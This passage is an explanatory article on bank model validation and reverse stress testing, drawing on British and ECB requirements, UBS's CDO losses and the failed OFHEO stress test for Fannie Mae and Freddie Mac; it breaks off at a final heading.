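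The insurer AIG, which the US government rescued in 2008, shows how misleading a calm period can be. Glasserman and colleagues reproduced a ranking of US financial firms by how far their shares fell, on average, on the stock market's worst days between June 2006 and June 2007. AIG came 100th, with an average fall of 0.71%, compared with 3.36% for the top firm. Statistical tests placed nearly all of the top 50 firms above AIG with high confidence, but share prices from those months contained little sign of the losses to come. The researchers attribute AIG's low rank to the limits of measuring systemic risk from stock market data alone.

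A challenger model with different factors or links can expose some of the champion model's omissions. The bank can use the challenger to recalculate losses in scenarios it would survive according to the champion. At (3, 3), a champion without the interaction gives a loss of $21 million and a challenger with it gives $30 million, which would change whether the bank is judged to survive. A challenger cannot expose an omission it shares with the champion, so the people listing possible causes of failure should also consider factors that neither model includes.

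Adding every conceivable factor creates a different problem. A model with 20 factors has 190 correlations to estimate, and one with 310 has 47,895, far more than the data on past crises can support. Pritsker proposes selecting and combining variables by how well they explain a measure of risk to the whole banking system. This makes the search more manageable, but someone still has to choose the right candidate variables.

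## What have banks' reverse stress tests shown in practice?

Regulators began to require reverse stress tests after the financial crisis. Langton (2009) reported in *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement* that the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's main financial regulator, had given firms 12 months to comply. The FSA thought that firms' stress testing was not robust enough and had too little influence on senior managers' decisions, according to Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Regulator introduces new stress test rules*.

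### Testing a business plan to failure

The British rule, set out in the PRA Rulebook's *Reverse stress testing*, covered banks, building societies, most insurers and larger investment firms, such as those managing at least £10 billion. Each firm had to test its business plan "to failure" by identifying a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable and assessing how likely they were. If the risk was unacceptably high by the firm's own standards, the firm had to take measures to reduce it. The board or senior managers had to approve the results at least once a year.

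The FSA defined failure as the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and the firm can no longer do business. Its trading partners might refuse to deal with it, for example, or its shareholders might refuse to provide new capital. The FSA warned that this could happen well before the firm ran out of money.

The definition matters a lot for the small bank in the previous section, which had about a 4 in 10 million chance of losing all $30 million of its capital in a year under a normal distribution. If the bank's lenders would withdraw once it had lost $15 million, the most likely ruinous scenario is only half as severe and the chance of ruin rises to about 1 in 150. Managers have to estimate that $15 million threshold by judging how their lenders would react, because they cannot calculate it from a model of house prices and unemployment.

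The FSA held question-and-answer sessions for firms in 2010 and published its replies in *Reverse stress-testing surgeries* (2011). A firm could begin with a cause of failure, such as investors noticing its heavy exposure to a risky industry. It could also begin with a later stage, such as trading partners refusing to deal with it or its revenue disappearing, and work out how that might happen. Firms had to consider both slow declines over three to five years and sudden events such as the discovery of a large fraud. They could also consider scenarios in which they took too little risk and lost business to competitors.

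The firm had to select, from a wide list, the scenarios most likely to have occurred if it failed. Each scenario had to cause the firm to fail even after its managers had tried every credible rescue then available. The FSA provided no template, and it accepted a ranking of the scenarios instead of probabilities.

Firms first described every scenario in words, then added calculations where appropriate and possible. The FSA expected large, complex firms to provide detailed calculations from the outset, but it accepted that smaller firms might always rely mainly on descriptions. A subsidiary that mattered little to its group's risk, and whose survival depended on the group, could simply refer to the group's test.

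Descriptions can cover dangers that rarely appear among a model's risk factors, such as fraud or the collapse of an important supplier, but they reveal little about how close a firm is to failure. Almost any bank could truthfully write that a deep recession might frighten away its lenders, and its board would still not know whether the bank could survive a recession of two standard deviations or four.

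The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which took over the supervision of British banks in 2013, kept the requirement. Under the PRA's *Reverse stress testing* (2023), the firms covered must still test their business plans to failure, and failure is defined as before. The requirement is now in the part of the PRA's rules on firms' internal capital assessments.

### A fall of three percentage points

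British firms submit their tests to the supervisor in private, but the European Central Bank (ECB) has published combined results from its own exercise. It announced the exercise in December 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *ECB to conduct reverse geopolitical risk stress test*, 2025) and asked the 110 banks it supervises directly to design geopolitical scenarios that would damage them.

Buch (2025), the chair of the ECB's supervisory board, had explained the choice of method that September in *Stress tests in uncertain times*. She argued that nobody can assign probabilities to much of today's uncertainty, so models based on past data will miss some of it. Every bank faces the same scenario in the regular European stress test, whereas a reverse test could reveal weaknesses particular to each bank.

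According to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), each scenario had to lower the bank's CET1 ratio by at least 300 basis points, or three percentage points. The ECB based this target on past falls in capital. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, the median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points in years when a national banking sector in the European Union lost capital, so the ECB considered 300 conservative but not excessively severe. About 20% of the banks chose a higher figure.

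Few banks would fail after such a loss. A bank that started with a CET1 ratio of 10% would still have 7%, above the international minimum of 4.5%. The ECB's exercise was therefore milder than the British test to failure. The milder target lets supervisors compare the scenarios with past episodes, because banking sectors have suffered losses of roughly this size. But a bank could complete the exercise without learning what would make it fail.

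Banks could assume that interest rates would change, but not that governments would provide support they had not already approved. They had to explain how events would affect them through financial markets, the wider economy, and threats to safety and security such as war damage and cyberattacks. They also reported the effects on their liquidity (their ability to pay what they owe on time) and listed the actions they would take to recover.

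### Which crises did the banks imagine?

Each bank could name up to five triggers. The most common included military conflict, disrupted supplies of goods or energy, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks. Many banks described an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a breakdown in trade between China and the United States, or tensions in the Taiwan Strait. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage for much of the Gulf's oil.

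War in Iran and the closure of the strait threatened a global energy shock in late February 2026, less than three months after the ECB's request. The Risk.net article *Crisis?* (2026) reports that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs. KPMG (2026), a consultancy, reports more favourably that although most banks had settled on their scenarios well before the fighting began, many of those scenarios involved damage from higher energy prices, which the war then caused. A bank that had imagined a different conflict could therefore still have studied the relevant kind of loss.

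Counting correct predictions is a poor way to judge the exercise, because the ECB had asked for the scenarios most relevant to each bank, not the most likely ones. KPMG describes a more serious weakness, which is that few banks had enough data to work out which of their borrowers would suffer when the conflict also disrupted supplies of helium, urea and synthetic polymers. A bank could therefore have predicted the closure of the strait and still have underestimated its loan losses.

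The banks' scenarios included ordinary recessions and stagflation, in which the economy weakens while prices rise quickly. Most of the damage came from bad loans or lower net interest income, which is the difference between what a bank earns on loans and what it pays for funding. Military conflicts did particular harm to loans in agriculture, accommodation and food services, while cyberattacks hit manufacturing and transport.

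The ECB judged most of these links economically meaningful, but some banks' calculations did not match the scenarios they described. For instance, a bank that lends heavily to shipping companies should not describe a blockade and then calculate that most of its losses would come from mortgages. In some cases the ECB could find no clear connection between the simulation and the bank's most vulnerable portfolios.

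### A safe bank or an unresponsive model?

The ECB compared the shocks in each scenario with the historical record for variables such as economic growth, unemployment and property prices. Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. If a bank's scenario is statistically implausible, the ECB thinks the bank may really be low-risk, or its models may respond too little to bad conditions.

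Suppose two banks must each find the most likely scenario that would cost them $12 million. Bank A's model uses the same losses as earlier, and bank B's model uses losses half as large. The formula from the previous section, with a correlation of 0.5 and a normal distribution, gives these results.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loss per standard deviation fall in house prices | $3 million | $1.5 million |
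| Loss per standard deviation rise in unemployment | $4 million | $2 million |
| Fall in house prices in the scenario (standard deviations) | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| Rise in unemployment in the scenario (standard deviations) | 1.78 | 3.57 |
| Chance of losing at least $12 million in a year | 1 in 40 | 1 in 25,000 |

If one standard deviation of unemployment is 1.5 percentage points, unemployment rises by 2.7 points in bank A's scenario and by 5.4 in bank B's. Bank B may have safer borrowers. Another possibility, which Buch had warned of, is that governments absorbed much of the damage from the pandemic and the energy crisis. A model fitted to those years may show only a weak link between the economy and loan losses. If government support covered half the losses in bank B's data, its developers would arrive at $1.5 million and $2 million even if its loans were as risky as bank A's.

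The ECB's ban on assuming new government support would not correct this error, because Bank B could leave all support out of its scenario and still calculate the losses with a model that reflects past support.

In an ordinary stress test, an unresponsive model makes a bank look strong. If a supervisor sets both movements at two standard deviations, bank A reports a loss of $14 million and bank B only $7 million. In a reverse test the loss is fixed, so an unresponsive model produces an extreme scenario instead of a reassuringly small loss. The reverse test therefore checks the model as well as the bank, because an economist who has never seen bank B's model can ask why unemployment would have to rise by 5.4 points for the bank to lose $12 million.

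A reverse stress test cannot show whether a loan book is safe or the model is unresponsive, because both lead to the same scenario. To tell them apart, a supervisor needs other evidence, such as losses on similar loans at another bank or in a recession with little government support. A challenger model would help only if its developers had used different data.

A flawed model can still produce a plausible scenario. For example, a model that exaggerates the effect of unemployment and ignores house prices could reach the target with a moderate recession. The ECB found that some banks' results responded unusually strongly or weakly to the economy, and that others moved in unexpected directions, such as loan losses falling under stress. It published the severity of each bank's shocks without naming the banks, and did not estimate how many extreme scenarios came from faulty models.

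### Losses without a loss of confidence

Several banks expected to lose three percentage points of their capital ratio with hardly any effect on their liquidity. The liquidity coverage ratio, a standard measure, compares a bank's easily sold assets with the net cash it would expect to pay out over 30 days of stress, and the minimum is 100%. The median bank started at 186% and expected to have 163% after a year in its scenario. Some banks projected ratios below 100% in foreign currencies, but several others projected little or no change in their foreign-currency liquidity.

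These projections matter because lenders and depositors can withdraw their money when they learn of large losses, which is how a bank fails under the British definition. The bank may then have to sell assets quickly at low prices, and the extra losses can cause more lenders to withdraw. Banks that calculate capital and liquidity separately will miss this spiral. In its press release on the results, the ECB (2026) promised to follow up with the banks concerned.

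Some banks were also too optimistic about how much their balance sheets would grow. Most expected slower growth than in normal conditions, but not widespread shrinkage. New loans bring in interest that offsets losses, so a bank that wrongly expects to keep growing will overestimate the shock it can withstand.

Growth also lowers the CET1 ratio directly. If a bank with $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets increases those assets by 5% and earns an extra $100 million from them, its ratio falls from 10% to 9.6%. That is 0.4 percentage points of the ECB's three-point target, with no defaults. A supervisor needs to know how much of the fall comes from losses and how much from growth.

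### Rescue plans that many banks share

The ECB also asked banks what they would do if their scenarios came true. The banks that estimated the effects of their actions expected to reverse a material share of the fall in capital, but many banks planned the same actions.

| Planned action | Share of banks |
|---|---:|
| Suspend dividends or cut other payouts | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
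| Tighten lending criteria | 47% |
| Cut costs | 44% |
| Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% |
| Raise capital or issue shares | 22% |

Selling loans raises a bank's capital ratio only if buyers pay close enough to full price. Suppose the bank above has fallen to $7 billion of capital, with risk-weighted assets still at $100 billion, and sells $10 billion of company loans with a weight of 100%. At full price, the sale raises its ratio from 7% to 7.8%. At a discount of 5%, the bank loses $500 million and the ratio rises to only 7.2%. At a discount of 7%, the ratio stays at 7%, and any larger discount lowers it. If 40% of banks try to sell at once, large discounts become much more likely. The ECB criticised some banks for expecting ambitious prices, and van Wiggen (2026) notes in *How do you break a bank?* that such sales would not be feasible during widespread market stress.

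Cutting dividends does not require a buyer, but it may alarm the investors a bank hopes to raise capital from. Restricting new loans protects one bank's capital, but if half of all banks do it, companies that need to refinance may default and deepen the recession. The banks' models could leave out this effect because each bank took the state of the economy as given when calculating the benefit of its own actions.

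Overconfidence in rescue plans would affect the British test differently from the ECB's. In the ECB's exercise, a bank with an unrealistic plan reports too strong a recovery from its chosen scenario. A British firm must submit scenarios that would make it fail despite its rescue plans, so a firm with an unrealistic plan may leave out a dangerous scenario because it wrongly expects to survive it.

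### Does a bank have reason to look hard?

The direct consequences of a reverse stress test are mild. The ECB will discuss weaknesses with each bank and may take them into account when it assesses the bank's governance. That assessment can affect the bank's Pillar 2 requirement, which is capital that supervisors set individually and the bank must hold. But the ECB ruled out any resulting change to its Pillar 2 guidance, the extra capital it expects a bank to hold for periods of stress. To limit costs, it also let the exercise replace a stress test banks would otherwise have had to submit.

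The FSA had taken a similar approach. Hamilton (2010) explains in *UK FSA Mandates Reverse Stress Testing in New Stress Testing Regime* that the FSA regarded reverse stress testing mainly as a tool for managers, not as a way to set capital. If a submission was poor, the FSA would give feedback and let the firm try again. It could raise capital requirements if a test revealed wider failings in a firm's risk management, and it could order a firm to reduce a serious risk of failure.

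There is a good argument against raising a bank's capital requirement for each weakness it discloses, because that would give managers a reason to disclose very few. But removing the penalty does not reward them for a difficult search. Although managers have their own reasons to want the bank to survive, a serious finding may force them to give up a profitable business. If they never find the weakness, they can keep the business, and the supervisor may not learn of the danger.

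A bank can also meet the formal requirement with a scenario so remote that nobody has to act on it. The small bank could truthfully report that a rise of 7.5 standard deviations in unemployment alone would ruin it, and leave out the much more likely combination of rising unemployment and a housing slump. The FSA's instruction to choose the most likely failures should have excluded the remote scenario. Firms had to explain how they chose their final scenarios, but they did not have to calculate probabilities or document the scenarios they dismissed. An examiner might therefore have had to repeat much of the search to discover a missing scenario.

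Managers may also prefer scenarios with causes outside the bank, because a failure that starts with reckless lending, unlike one caused by a war, reflects on the people who approve the test. The ECB's geopolitical theme required banks to consider outside causes. When the ECB asked about operational threats, 86 of the 110 banks listed cyberattacks and only 10 listed internal fraud. This is weak evidence of reluctance to examine internal causes, since a geopolitical crisis is more likely to bring cyberattacks than fraud by employees. It does show that one themed exercise cannot cover all the ways a bank might fail.

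Supervisors can compensate for some of these incentives by comparing banks' scenarios. A bank doesn't choose its competitors' scenarios, so if its own is unusually extreme, it stands out. The comparison works less well if all the banks make the same mistake, such as fitting their models to data from years of generous government support.

Banks could also ask their validators to find a failure more likely than the one managers had chosen. The FSA expected boards to suggest possible causes of failure and to challenge the results, but directors may lack the time or technical skill for a thorough search. If validators and managers accepted the same measure of plausibility, it would be easy to tell whether the validators had succeeded. Keeping the dismissed scenarios would let the next team check them.

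### Have the tests changed any decisions?

Little public evidence links a reverse stress test to a specific change a bank made. The British submissions are private, and the FSA's answers to firms describe how it hoped they would use the results. The ECB's list of rescue actions covers what banks would do in a future crisis, not what they changed after the exercise. Van Wiggen points out that investors cannot easily identify the weaker banks from sector averages, though the banks' own disclosures may provide more detail.

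Buch argues that the ECB's regular stress tests encourage banks to invest in their models and may lead them to adjust the risks they take. Those tests help determine how much capital the ECB expects each bank to hold, so they give managers a stronger reason to respond than the 2026 exercise did. The 2026 exercise did produce a list of faults for supervisors to pursue. If the banks' next liquidity projections improve, that would be some evidence that it worked.

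Changes in lending would be stronger evidence. The ECB could measure each bank's lending to the industries hit hardest in its scenario, before the exercise and again a year or two later. If the test influenced banks, those that found large losses in an industry would have reduced their exposure to it, or added protection against losses, more than similar banks whose scenarios did little damage there. The ECB would have to allow for the war in Iran, which gave every bank a reason to reconsider its exposure to energy prices, whatever it had learned from the test.

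## Why did validation not prevent the losses of 2007 and 2008?

Most of the checks described so far were available to banks before the financial crisis. The OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000), a bulletin for all US national banks, set out three ways to validate a model: independently reviewing its logic, comparing it with other models, and comparing its predictions with later events. In 2007, American house prices were falling and many people with subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit histories) had stopped paying. Some of the world's largest banks then found that securities they had considered almost risk-free could lose much of their value.

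### The advice of 2000

The OCC wanted validators to record their tests and their reasons for approving a new model, and internal auditors to make sure that no model was used without that approval. Some of the warnings in its bulletin fit the later crisis well. The OCC warned that managers often mistake a risk estimate for the worst possible case, and that a small change in a model's assumptions can conceal a trading loss or a breach of a risk limit. It had seen several banks suffer serious harm by relying on wrong estimates or reading too much into a model's results, and in many more cases only luck had prevented large losses.

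The requirements were weaker than the warnings. Validators had to be independent of the model's builders only "to the extent feasible", and a small bank without independent reviewers could rely on its senior managers' approval instead. The amount of validation was also supposed to reflect senior management's view of its costs and benefits. The people responsible for a profitable business could therefore influence how closely its models were examined.

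The OCC recommended market prices as a benchmark and called them the "True Model". They are a good check when one bank misprices a security that everyone else prices correctly. In a boom, however, the whole market may share the bank's optimism, and a valuation that is too high will then look correct. The OCC also encouraged banks to show managers how results would change under "reasonable alternatives" to the main assumptions, but it did not specify who decides what is reasonable.

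The bulletin applied only to American national banks. The worst of the documented failures occurred elsewhere, at the Swiss bank UBS and at two American mortgage companies with their own regulator. They show how the methods the bulletin recommended can miss a disaster, though they are not evidence of how well the bulletin worked at the banks it covered.

### Fifty billion dollars outside the model

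UBS wrote down its American mortgage and consumer-debt securities by $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a report on the losses by the bank's supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission. About half of this, $21.7 billion, came from one type of security.

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a security backed by a pool of other securities, which in this case were backed largely by subprime mortgages. It has layers called tranches. The lowest absorbs the first losses, and the top one, called super senior, loses nothing until losses have wiped out all the others. Rating agencies gave the super senior tranches their highest grade, AAA.

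A simplified example shows why that grade was misleading. Suppose each mortgage security in the pool is untouched until its mortgages have lost 4% of their value, and is worthless once they have lost 8%. The CDO's lower tranches absorb the first 40% of losses on the pool, and the super senior tranche makes up the other 60%. If all the mortgages do equally badly and lose m%, with m between 5.6 and 8, the share of the super senior tranche that is lost is

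(m − 5.6) / 2.4.

| Loss on the mortgages | Loss on the CDO's pool | Loss on the super senior tranche |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 25% | 0% |
| 6% | 50% | 17% |
| 7% | 75% | 58% |
| 8% | 100% | 100% |

If mortgage losses had never exceeded 5%, the historical record would contain no loss on the super senior tranche, even though mortgage losses of 8% would wipe the tranche out.

UBS created CDOs, sold parts of them to investors and kept the super senior tranches, whose yields were too low to attract many buyers. The bank could borrow cheaply enough to make a small profit on these tranches, but it needed a very large holding to earn much. It held about $50 billion of them by the start of the crisis and eventually wrote down 43% of that amount.

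UBS treated the tranches as "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to its VaR, so they did not appear in important internal risk reports. A limit on their face value would have restricted the holdings even with a faulty VaR, but most of the business lines had no such limit.

The bank's treatment of hedges hid more of the risk. UBS bought protection against losses on some tranches, then left the protected holdings out of the totals it gave senior managers. Some of this protection covered only losses up to the first 2% to 4% of a holding's value. If a $1 billion holding was protected for the first 3% and lost 20% of its value, UBS would recover $30 million and lose $170 million, but senior managers would have seen an exposure of zero. UBS bought other protection from specialist bond insurers and did not allow for the higher chance that these insurers would fail if the CDOs they had insured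 lost value.

A validator could have checked the VaR formula, the code and the data for every position in the model without finding this problem. Finding it required comparing the model's positions with a full list of what the bank owned. The Swiss report covers UBS's risk controllers and internal auditors but does not discuss a separate validation unit, so it is better evidence about the bank's risk management as a whole than about its model validation.

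### The same ratings and the same calm years

The AAA rating was the main reason UBS saw so little risk in the tranches. The rating agencies had not allowed for how sensitive CDOs were to defaults. Once UBS accepted the rating, its VaR, stress tests and risk reports all relied on the same optimistic view, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission described this as a chain reaction.

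Other firms made the same error. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) is a study of eleven large banks and securities firms by supervisors from five countries. It found that super senior tranches were too new to have a long price history, so some of the firms that later struggled estimated their volatility from the prices of top-rated company bonds. But such a bond usually loses value because of trouble at one company, while a CDO is most vulnerable to events that hurt many borrowers at once.

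The choice of substitute largely determined the VaR. Suppose a bank holds $50 billion of these tranches and assumes their value has a daily standard deviation of 0.02%. Its one-day 99% VaR is 2.326 × 0.0002 × $50 billion, or about $23 million. With a standard deviation of 1%, the VaR would be about $1.2 billion. A validator who checked only whether the developers had measured company bond volatility correctly would have approved the lower figure.

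Recent history was misleading even for securities with plenty of data. UBS's VaR and stress tests relied on five years of "relatively positive growth", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a news article on the bank's own account of its losses. When the firms in the supervisors' study recalculated VaR using data from the crisis, most figures rose by 30% to 80%, and some at least tripled.

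Backtesting gave little warning because the losses had already begun by the time the exceptions accumulated. In the third quarter of 2007, the eleven firms each reported between 2 and 16 VaR exceptions. A correct 99% VaR model would average about 0.6 exceptions a quarter. It would produce two or more by chance in about 13% of quarters, but 16 would be practically impossible.

Backtests would not have given earlier warning of losses on many of the CDOs, because some firms kept valuing rarely traded tranches at or near face value while the mortgages behind them deteriorated. A security whose recorded price never changes produces no recorded loss, and therefore no backtesting exceptions. When these firms revised the prices, months of losses appeared at once. A backtest compares a model with actual losses only if the prices come from real trades or an independent valuation.

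### Who could reject a severe scenario?

Stress tests are supposed to cover events missing from recent data. UBS's top executives managed risk mainly through these tests, but the bank had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that the bank's governing bodies had not challenged its stress scenarios enough. The actual shocks were far larger than any in its tests.

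UBS was not unusual. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) reports that before the crisis, the losses in banks' "severe" scenarios were typically no more than a quarter's earnings, and usually much less. A bank could have taken such a loss and still made a profit for the year. The bank from earlier sections has $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets. If it earns $1 billion a year, losing a quarter's earnings would lower its capital ratio from 10% to 9.75%. The ECB's 2026 exercise required a fall of 3 percentage points, which is twelve times as large.

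Risk managers at many banks struggled to win support for harsher stress tests, and boards and senior managers often considered extreme or unfamiliar scenarios implausible. Their doubts were partly understandable, because at certain banks the risk department ran its tests mechanically and had little contact with the business, whose staff did not find the results credible. It is useful for managers to reject badly designed scenarios, but these managers judged plausibility by their experience of the same calm years that the models were based on, and accepting a scenario might have forced them to shrink a profitable business.

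The tests also left out how one loss could cause another. Many included a fall in prices but assumed that the bank could still sell its securities. In the crisis, buyers withdrew because they could not tell what CDOs were worth. Banks then had to keep loans they had planned to sell, lend less to one another and sell whatever they could, which lowered the prices of other assets. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, banks generally underestimated these links because extreme reactions carry little weight in models based on historical data.

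A formal measure of plausibility, such as the Mahalanobis distance, would not have solved the problem by itself, because a measure fitted to data from five good years would have made a national housing crash look extremely remote. Britain's 2009 reverse stress testing rule addressed managers' veto over scenarios more directly. It required them to explain how their firm could fail, so they could no longer choose a scenario that cost only a quarter's earnings.

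### Warnings without consequences

Internal auditors at UBS had noticed part of the problem. While discussing losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment unit that UBS closed in May 2007, they told a group risk committee that the tranches protecting a super senior CDO could disappear suddenly in a falling market. Neither the bank's own inquiry nor the supervisor's found evidence that anyone followed up on the observation. The committee did ask whether the investment bank had similar risks, but it did not get an answer until after the crisis had begun.

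UBS also employed analysts who published research on subprime mortgages and gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?". From early 2007, they considered whether models could value subprime securities properly or whether a market index, the ABX, gave a better price. The bank therefore had the beginnings of a challenger to its own valuations. Yet its CDO and mortgage-securities desks were asking for higher risk limits that year, and a planning paper from the end of May predicted considerable growth in the business.

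Giving these analysts more influence might not have saved UBS, because they did not expect AAA securities to lose value and gave no warning about them. Internal auditors often criticised the investment bank's computer systems and approval procedures, but they did not warn about subprime securities in any of their many audits there either.

Approval often came too late to matter. UBS reviewed some of its hedging deals one at a time, after it had acquired or kept the CDOs they were meant to protect, so refusing a hedge would have left the bank with the CDO and less protection. In mid-2007 UBS was preparing a review of the whole business, which might have led to a limit on its size, but the bank abandoned the review when the market collapsed. Traders also pressed risk controllers daily for quick, favourable decisions, and the controllers tended to do their checks as quickly and sparingly as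 possible.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for the sake of bonuses, or that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it. The desk was still adding super senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, which supports this view. UBS's own report nevertheless criticised pay that rewarded short-term profits. The two findings are compatible, since people can sincerely believe that a position is safe while its profits give them little reason to look for evidence that it isn't.

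Useful knowledge also failed to spread within other banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision notes that retail lenders at some banks were reducing their exposure to subprime mortgages while traders at the same banks remained optimistic about securities backed by those mortgages. The American guidance of 2011 made influence one of the conditions of effective challenge.

### A stress test that nobody updated

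Other models work at first but fail when the world changes. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans in mid-2008. From 2002, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), required them to hold enough capital to survive a ten-year stress test. OFHEO had spent almost a decade developing the test and had published the details for comment. Three prominent economists, writing in the series *Fannie Mae Papers*, concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

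Both companies reported more than enough capital to pass the test in all 24 quarters the rule was in force. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO used a form of logistic regression to model whether a borrower would default, repay the loan early or do neither in each quarter. It estimated the weights from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated them.

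The original estimates were good. OFHEO's weight for loans worth more than 90% of the home's price was 0.233, and its weight for loans of 60% or less was −1.150. The difference of 1.383 means that borrowers in the first group were about four times as likely to default as otherwise similar borrowers in the second (e^1.383 ≈ 4). When Frame and colleagues fitted the same formula to a different data set covering 1994 to 2000, their weights implied a ratio of 3.5. A validator who repeated the work in 2002 would have had good reason to approve the model.

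By the end of 2008, the ratio estimated from the previous seven years of data was 16, but OFHEO's model still used 4. Even when given the actual path of house prices, the model predicted two-year default rates of about 0.5% for both 2007 and 2008. The true rates were about 2% and 2.5%. Re-estimating the weights every quarter cut the errors after 2006 by about half.

Frame and colleagues then calculated the capital the companies would have needed under OFHEO's own stress scenario. The legal minimum capital for mortgage guarantees was 0.45% of the loans.

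| Version of the model | Expected net loss in the third quarter of 2008 | When the loss first exceeded 0.45% |
|---|---:|---|
| OFHEO's original | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with more variables | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 |

The third version added borrowers' credit scores, whether they had documented their income, local unemployment and county house prices. Local unemployment and house prices improved the forecasts most, while credit scores and documentation made little difference.

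The scenario was also too mild. House prices in it fell by 11% from their peak, compared with about 18% in the actual crisis. The scenario also had prices rising by 2% over the first ten quarters, even though loans are most likely to default within their first few years. With the actual fall in prices and the best version of the model, the expected loss reached 0.67% in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the government took over.

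Even this improved test would have been reassuring for most of the period because it covered only loans the companies already had. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 or 2007. The improved test implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which the researchers did not find believable. Government auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans because any assumptions about them would be speculative. The concern was reasonable, but leaving out future loans amounted to assuming that new lending would add no risk.

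OFHEO had reasons not to change the model. The law required it to publish enough detail for anyone to run the test, and each material change would have been slow and cumbersome. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had great political influence, while OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget. The political explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, since Frame and colleagues do not describe the companies blocking a proposal to re-estimate the model. The legal explanation is relevant to the Federal Reserve's new practice of consulting the public on its stress-test models. If consultation slows every correction, errors can remain in the models for longer.

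### Why did some firms lose less?

The eleven firms in the supervisors' study faced the same markets but had very different results. The supervisors interviewed senior managers in November 2007 and discussed the findings with the industry the following February. Firms that had coped better tended to distrust credit ratings and employed people who could examine the loans behind a complex security. The few that had their own valuation models for super senior mortgage tranches before the third quarter of 2007 generally avoided large unexpected write-downs on them. These models were useful challengers because they used information about the loans rather than repeating the rating.

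Some of these firms also tested their valuations by selling part of a holding. Suppose a bank values $5 billion of CDOs at full price but can sell $50 million of them for only 92% of that. If the rest are worth the same, the bank has already lost $400 million. It has to judge whether one small trade is representative, and selling the rest could push the price lower, but even one sale is better evidence than an untested price.

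The firms that performed better used several measures of risk with different assumptions. One was the face value of their holdings, which requires no estimate of volatility or correlation. Firms in greater difficulty tended to rely on one or a few measures and to accept the results mechanically. Several of their measures assigned no risk to a bond combined with insurance against its default, on the assumption that the prices of the two would keep moving together.

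Managers at some of the firms also raised concerns with top executives as early as mid-2006, which left up to a year to sell or hedge while it was still affordable. Some firms reduced their CDO holdings because defaults were rising in their consumer-lending businesses. The Senior Supervisors Group did not find that a lack of independence was a problem at any of the firms. Risk managers at the firms that struggled had less contact with the heads of the business, while those at firms that avoided large losses had authority as well as independence. A validation policy focused on separating model builders from validators would not have addressed this difference.

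This evidence has limits. When the supervisors assessed the firms' practices, they already knew which firms had lost money, and hindsight can make a lucky decision look like good management. Some firms had recognised the risks and accepted them anyway. The study also ended before the worst of the crisis, so a firm that looked well run at the end of 2007 might have done badly in 2008.

### Did stronger risk departments protect banks?

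In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli studied a larger sample of 72 listed American banking groups, which together held 78% of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007. They used company filings for 1994 to 2009 to build a yearly index of the strength and independence of each group's risk management, so their measure did not depend on supervisors' impressions.

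Four parts of the index concern the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of risk across the group. They record whether the group had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two record whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience and whether the committee met more often than average. Principal component analysis combined the six into the weighted sum that captured the most variation among the groups.

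The index measures influence indirectly, assuming that a well-paid senior risk officer is harder to ignore than a junior one. By 2008 every group in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished strong risk management from weak. Over the whole study, the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases, and about 69% of risk committees had no independent director with financial experience.

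The researchers averaged each group's index for 2005 and 2006 and compared it with the group's performance in 2007 and 2008. Groups with a higher index had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to assets and better share returns. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a group's shares on its worst 5% of trading days. Across all the years in the study, that average fall was 4.7%.

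Simple comparisons gave less consistent results. Groups with an above-median index had significantly lower tail risk on average, but the correlation between the index and the following year's tail risk was not statistically significant. Larger groups tended to have both stronger risk management and riskier businesses, so Ellul and Yerramilli also accounted for size and other characteristics. In a longer study covering 1995 to 2010, they also compared each group with itself over time to remove the effect of permanent differences between groups. A higher index still predicted lower tail risk in the following year.

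Cautious managers might both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous investments, in which case the officers would deserve less of the credit. Some evidence supports this, since groups that did badly in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than others in the following years and did not strengthen it more than the others did. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests to separate the two explanations and concluded that changes in attitudes to risk could not account for the whole result, but they consider both explanations important. The index contains no direct information about model validation, so the study supports giving critics a senior position more than it supports any particular way of testing models.

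### Could anyone have foreseen it?

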